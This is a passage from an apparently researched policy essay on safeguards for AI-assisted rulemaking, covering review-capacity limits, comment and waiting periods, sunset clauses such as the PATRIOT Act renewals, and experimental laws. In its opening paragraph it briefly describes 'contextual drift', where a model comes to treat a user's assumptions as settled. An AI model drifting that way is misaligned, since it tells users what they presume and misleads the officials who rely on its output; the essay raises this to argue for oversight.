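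The Ohren workshops are mild evidence that people use such information when they get it. But they learn very little from a notice that an agency "used AI", and soon every document will carry one. Even the final prompt may mislead them, because over a long conversation a model can come to treat the user's assumptions as settled, which Ascher calls "contextual drift". A useful record would therefore have to include the whole conversation. Publishing it could expose confidential legal advice and would give opponents thousands more pages to read, and staff who disliked the scrutiny might use a chatbot on their own phones instead. A reasonable compromise would be for agencies to publish full records only where the model affected the substance of the rule, and for an inspector to check that they had applied that limit honestly.

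### Producing no more than people can check

Ascher proposes that human capacity to oversee LLMs should be a "rate-limiting factor" on how much agencies use them. Suppose an agency's lawyers have 100 hours a week for checking and need 15 minutes to check a page properly, so they can check 400 pages a week. If the model writes 2,000, they must either leave 1,600 unread or spend only three minutes on each page. Under Ascher's rule, the agency would have the model write no more than 400 pages a week.

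Senior staff would give an extra review to the pages that could do the most harm. The agency should not use the model where checking an answer would take as long as working it out. Ascher is unsure whether comment summaries are faster to check than to produce, and suggests running a model on the comments from past rules and comparing the results with what staff found at the time.

No agency is known to have adopted the rule, so there is no direct evidence that it works. The House's drafting lawyers reportedly spend longer repairing AI drafts than writing their own, which supports the premise that checking is the bottleneck. Following the rule would mean giving up most of the promised speed. Ascher accepts this, and thinks the need for real review should rule out plans to automate most of the work of rulemaking.

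Officials can also easily fake compliance with the rule. A tired official can approve 2,000 pages as quickly as 400, and Ascher worries about this kind of rubber-stamping. An agency could measure the problem by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many its reviewers caught. But leaders who wanted volume would have no reason to do so, and Ascher does not suggest that courts should enforce the rule.

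### More proposals, more time

Ascher's limit protects the agency's staff, but the public can still run out of time to scrutinize proposals. In the earlier example, outside groups could spend 60 hours on each of ten proposals during a 60-day comment period. Spending as long on each of 50 proposals would take them 300 days.

A law could lengthen every comment period in proportion, so that all 50 closed after 300 days. It could instead let the agency have only ten proposals open at a time, for 60 days each. Either way, reviewers would get 60 hours for each proposal and the last proposals would close on day 300. With the limit, however, the first ten would close on day 60, and the average closing day would be 180. The limit is therefore better for the agency, which would also have to decide which proposals mattered most.

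No government appears to use either system. The closest existing practice is a discretionary extension, such as the 35 extra days for the airline fee rule. Both systems could delay a useful safety rule. An agency could evade them by packing ten changes into one document, so the count should be based on separate legal changes. It could also claim an emergency and skip comments altogether. The comment period should not grow with the number of *comments*, because opponents could then stall any rule by generating comments with a chatbot.

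Fixed waiting periods before a rule takes effect protect the time people need to organise, which AI shortens least. They cost little to run but are easy to ignore, and 119 major US rules had effective dates that were too early. Ignoring the wait needs a consequence, for instance that the rule has no legal force until the period has passed. The wait should also restart, perhaps for 30 days, when officials add evidence that their decision depends on. A restart would have given the airlines a few weeks to examine the Rupp study.

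Because real emergencies cannot wait for the full procedure, a government could act at once under a rule that expires after six months unless the rule has completed that procedure by then.

### Laws that expire

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This default matters because opponents of a permanent US statute must normally win over the House, the Senate and the president to repeal it, while its supporters need to hold only one of them. With a sunset clause, the supporters must normally win over all three to keep the law in force. Elbridge Gerry argued in the First Congress that without an expiry date on a tax law, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

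Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make legislators reconsider whether they needed an army and vote on it in front of their constituents. Each vote would also give the opposition an occasion to warn the public. A sunset clause could therefore give legislators time to reason, and opponents time to object, when a law passed without enough time for either.

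Renewing temporary laws takes up time that a legislature could spend on something else. In 1992, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. Kysar (2011) argues that temporary laws also bring legislators little new information, help them extract more from interest groups and make it hard for businesses and governments to plan. Gersen is less worried about the lobbying, because a three-year favour should be worth less to a lobbyist than a permanent one. But more groups might be able to afford a temporary favour.

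A sunset clause may also reduce opposition to a law when it is proposed. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 US adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They randomly varied the law's political leaning (liberal, conservative or neither) and its expiry date (none, fixed or dependent on an evaluation). Expiry dates did not raise support overall, but they made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws and more confident that a future Congress would change a law that failed. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws.

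Legislators may behave differently from survey participants, and the researchers could only guess at the reason for the imbalance. Still, an expiry date is a weaker reason to drop an objection if the law is unlikely to expire. In 2017, Congress gave many of its tax cuts an end date, which reduced their official ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said at the time that the dates were meant to hide the cost and that a later Congress would probably renew the cuts. In 2025, Congress made most of the cuts for individuals permanent.

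### The USA PATRIOT Act

The best-known test of a sunset clause came with the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry and President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes how the Act widened the government's surveillance powers. Previously, investigators of foreign spies and terrorists could demand records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms, and had to give specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power. Section 215 let them seek "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard of proof. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another.

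Many of the new powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a winter of debate, Congress renewed most of them in March 2006. Only three powers kept an expiry date: section 206, section 215, and the "lone wolf" power, added in 2004, to watch foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or state. The table tracks these three.

| Expiry date | What Congress did | Change to the powers |
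|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Short extensions, then renewal to the end of 2009 | Investigators had to show facts making records relevant; requests for library and medical records needed a senior FBI official |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended by two months | None |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended by a year | None |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended by three months | None |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended by four years | None |
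| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then renewed them to December 2019 | New limits on surveillance |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended by three months | None |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them expire | The law went back to its text of 25 October 2001 |

The deadlines led Congress to reconsider the powers only some of the time. Congress changed the substance at two of the eight and only moved the date at five. A deadline forces a vote but does not require anyone to show that a power is useful. In September 2009, the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never used the lone wolf power in an investigation, and Congress then extended that power six more times.

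The 2015 reform depended on Edward Snowden's leaks, which had revealed two years earlier that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Until then, even when section 215 came up for renewal, most people who wanted to contest it could not have known how it was being used. The leaks would have caused an outcry without a deadline, but the deadline gave critics leverage because defenders of the powers needed the critics' votes to renew them.

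Deadlines can also cause the haste they are meant to correct. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the House passed another renewal in the last week before the March 2020 deadline, without committee revision or floor amendments. The two chambers never agreed on a final bill, and the powers lapsed more than 18 years after the PATRIOT Act became law.

Even then, a clause in the original law let investigators keep using them in cases that began before the deadline or for offences committed before it.

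A more recent case shows how little a lapse may change at first. Section 702 of the same surveillance law lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans. In June 2026, it was about to expire for the first time after a failed vote in the House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. But companies still had to hand over the data, because a court authorises the collection a year at a time and the law allows it to continue until the authorisation ends, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

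*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before newly elected members took their seats. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants to add a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform. The lapse had strengthened his bargaining position, although it had not yet stopped the surveillance.

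### Reviews that lead to something

A mandatory review provides some information that a deadline alone does not. Many US states combine the two. The Mercatus Center (2015) describes a typical cycle of four to twelve years, in which legislative staff or state auditors study a law or a regulatory board and recommend ending it, changing it or leaving it alone.

Sunset reviews spread quickly in the late 1970s but soon fell from favour. Gersen reports that they required a good deal of work from agencies and committees for uncertain benefits, and cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who found that they had removed only trivial rules. Quandt's more recent *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is more encouraging. It reports that expiry dates for whole agencies are associated with the most consistent gains, although the gains vary between states. These expiry dates work best when expiry is a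 credible threat and renewal requires an active decision. Otherwise, Quandt writes, they become "symbolic deadlines".

How a law is renewed therefore matters. In their study of the many expiry dates in COVID-19 laws, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish laws that end automatically from those that depend on the legislature's positive or negative authorisation. Opponents have much less power over a rule that continues unless somebody objects than over one that ends unless a majority votes to keep it.

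AI could make reviews cheaper by gathering complaints, court cases and spending figures in a few days, which would answer the main objection to them in the 1970s. But AI would also help an agency write a polished defence of itself, or help a legislature renew 200 laws in one bill that nobody had read. Reviewers would need their own data and a limit on how many laws came up for review at once.

### Laws on trial

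An experimental law applies to some places or people for a limited time, so that officials can compare the results with what happens elsewhere. It is meant to catch errors that appear only when people live under a rule. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) gives the example of letting drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 kilometres an hour at weekends on certain highways, then comparing traffic and air quality with other roads. The statute that allows such an experiment should generally state the experiment's purpose, how long it will last and how officials will judge it.

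In 2018, more than 50 Dutch statutes allowed experiments of this kind, and France had a longer list. But Ranchordás finds that many of the experiments were poorly designed. If a city also repaired the faster roads during the trial, nobody could tell which change had improved the traffic. If officials chose only quiet roads, they would learn little about busy ones. Governments have ended experiments early, evaluated them badly and let politics decide the outcome. A bad experiment may be worse than none because it makes a political choice look scientific.

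Experiments also treat people unequally while they last, which is easier to defend for weekend speed limits than for disability benefits. One good use of experiments would be to test the AI tools themselves. A government could pick consultations at random, have people sort the responses to half of them and software sort the rest, and ask independent readers to count the serious objections each method missed.

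### When repeal is fast too

Easy reversal is a threat to people who rely on a law. A tool such as SweetREX can draft a rule's deletion as quickly as another tool can draft the rule. If each new government could undo the last one's work within weeks, people who lost an argument would soon get another chance, but a tenant who took a flat because of a rent cap could not count on the cap outlasting the lease. The two-percent minority that loses every vote would be even worse off, because its protections could disappear just as quickly.

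*Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), an earlier article by Ranchordás, argues that some temporary uncertainty is worth accepting to keep laws in step with society, which makes them more dependable in the long run. A family living on benefits has less room to adjust to that uncertainty than a telecoms company, which can plan around it.

Legislators could put expiry dates on powers the government holds over people and leave them off protections people hold against the government or each other. This rule would have put a deadline on section 215 but not on a ban on discrimination in lending. Many laws, however, both give the government power and protect people, so legislators would still have to argue about which mattered more. When the US ban on certain assault weapons expired after ten years, for example, gun owners regained a freedom and people who felt safer with the ban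 lost a protection.

Procedure is easier to agree on. A repeal can go through the same comment and waiting periods as the rule it removes, though the 2025 White House memo encourages the opposite. People who arranged their lives around the old rule can keep its benefits for a time, much as investigators kept their PATRIOT Act powers for existing cases. These safeguards also make bad laws last longer, which owners whose dogs faced destruction under the Dangerous Dogs Act would have found hard to accept.

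Formal reversibility, the legal power to undo a decision, also doesn't ensure that anyone can restore what existed before. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) treats temporary law as a kind of nudge, which can change people's habits permanently if it works. Suppose a city closes a street to cars for a year. When the order expires, cars may return, but by then the garage has shut, two cafés have opened and the bus company has redrawn its routes. Spending and dependence also make it harder to restore the earlier situation. The US government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702, and that reliance makes ending the programme in practice much harder than letting the statute lapse.

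The decision to use AI can also become irreversible. A department that dismisses the staff who read public comments can cancel the software contract later, but it will no longer have anyone who knows how to do the work. Ascher also warns that overreliance may erode the skills of the staff who remain. It would be prudent to have people sort part of every consultation by hand, which would preserve the skill and provide a regular check on the software.

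### Who has adopted these safeguards, and who could run them?

Governments have mostly adopted the safeguards that predate AI.

| Safeguard | Existing official use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Option to report no agreement | None known for AI mediators | Nobody has tested a threshold |
| Links to original responses | The UK's Consult dashboard | Only officials can use it |
| Correction by participants | None known as a general duty | Respondents rarely see how software read them |
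| Disclosure of AI use | European Parliament staff; UK transparency records; US agency inventories | MEPs are exempt, and HUD's inventory omits SweetREX |
| Limit on AI text to what staff can check | None known | It is only advice |
| More time when proposals multiply | Case-by-case extensions in the US | Agencies decide for themselves |
| Fixed waiting periods | 30 or 60 days for US rules | Agencies often miss the 60-day wait |
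| Sunset clauses and reviews | US Congress and states; many COVID-19 laws | Renewal can become routine |
| Experimental laws | The Netherlands and France | Weak evaluation |

Weinberg thinks public institutions are badly equipped to check AI tools. They lack staff who can judge a tool, so they depend on the company that sells it, and they routinely waive or neglect their right to audit it. There is no international standard for AI in public deliberation, although there is one for monitoring elections. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human analysts do, and would bar any tool that fails. That is the right test, but building it takes skilled people, and governments struggle to match the salaries they can earn elsewhere.

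Some safeguards need much more expertise than others. A city council with no technical staff can reject a group statement presented without its dissents and keep its comment periods at full length. Tracing how 50,000 responses are reflected in a summary, or running a fair trial of a new rule, requires analysts that many councils do not have.
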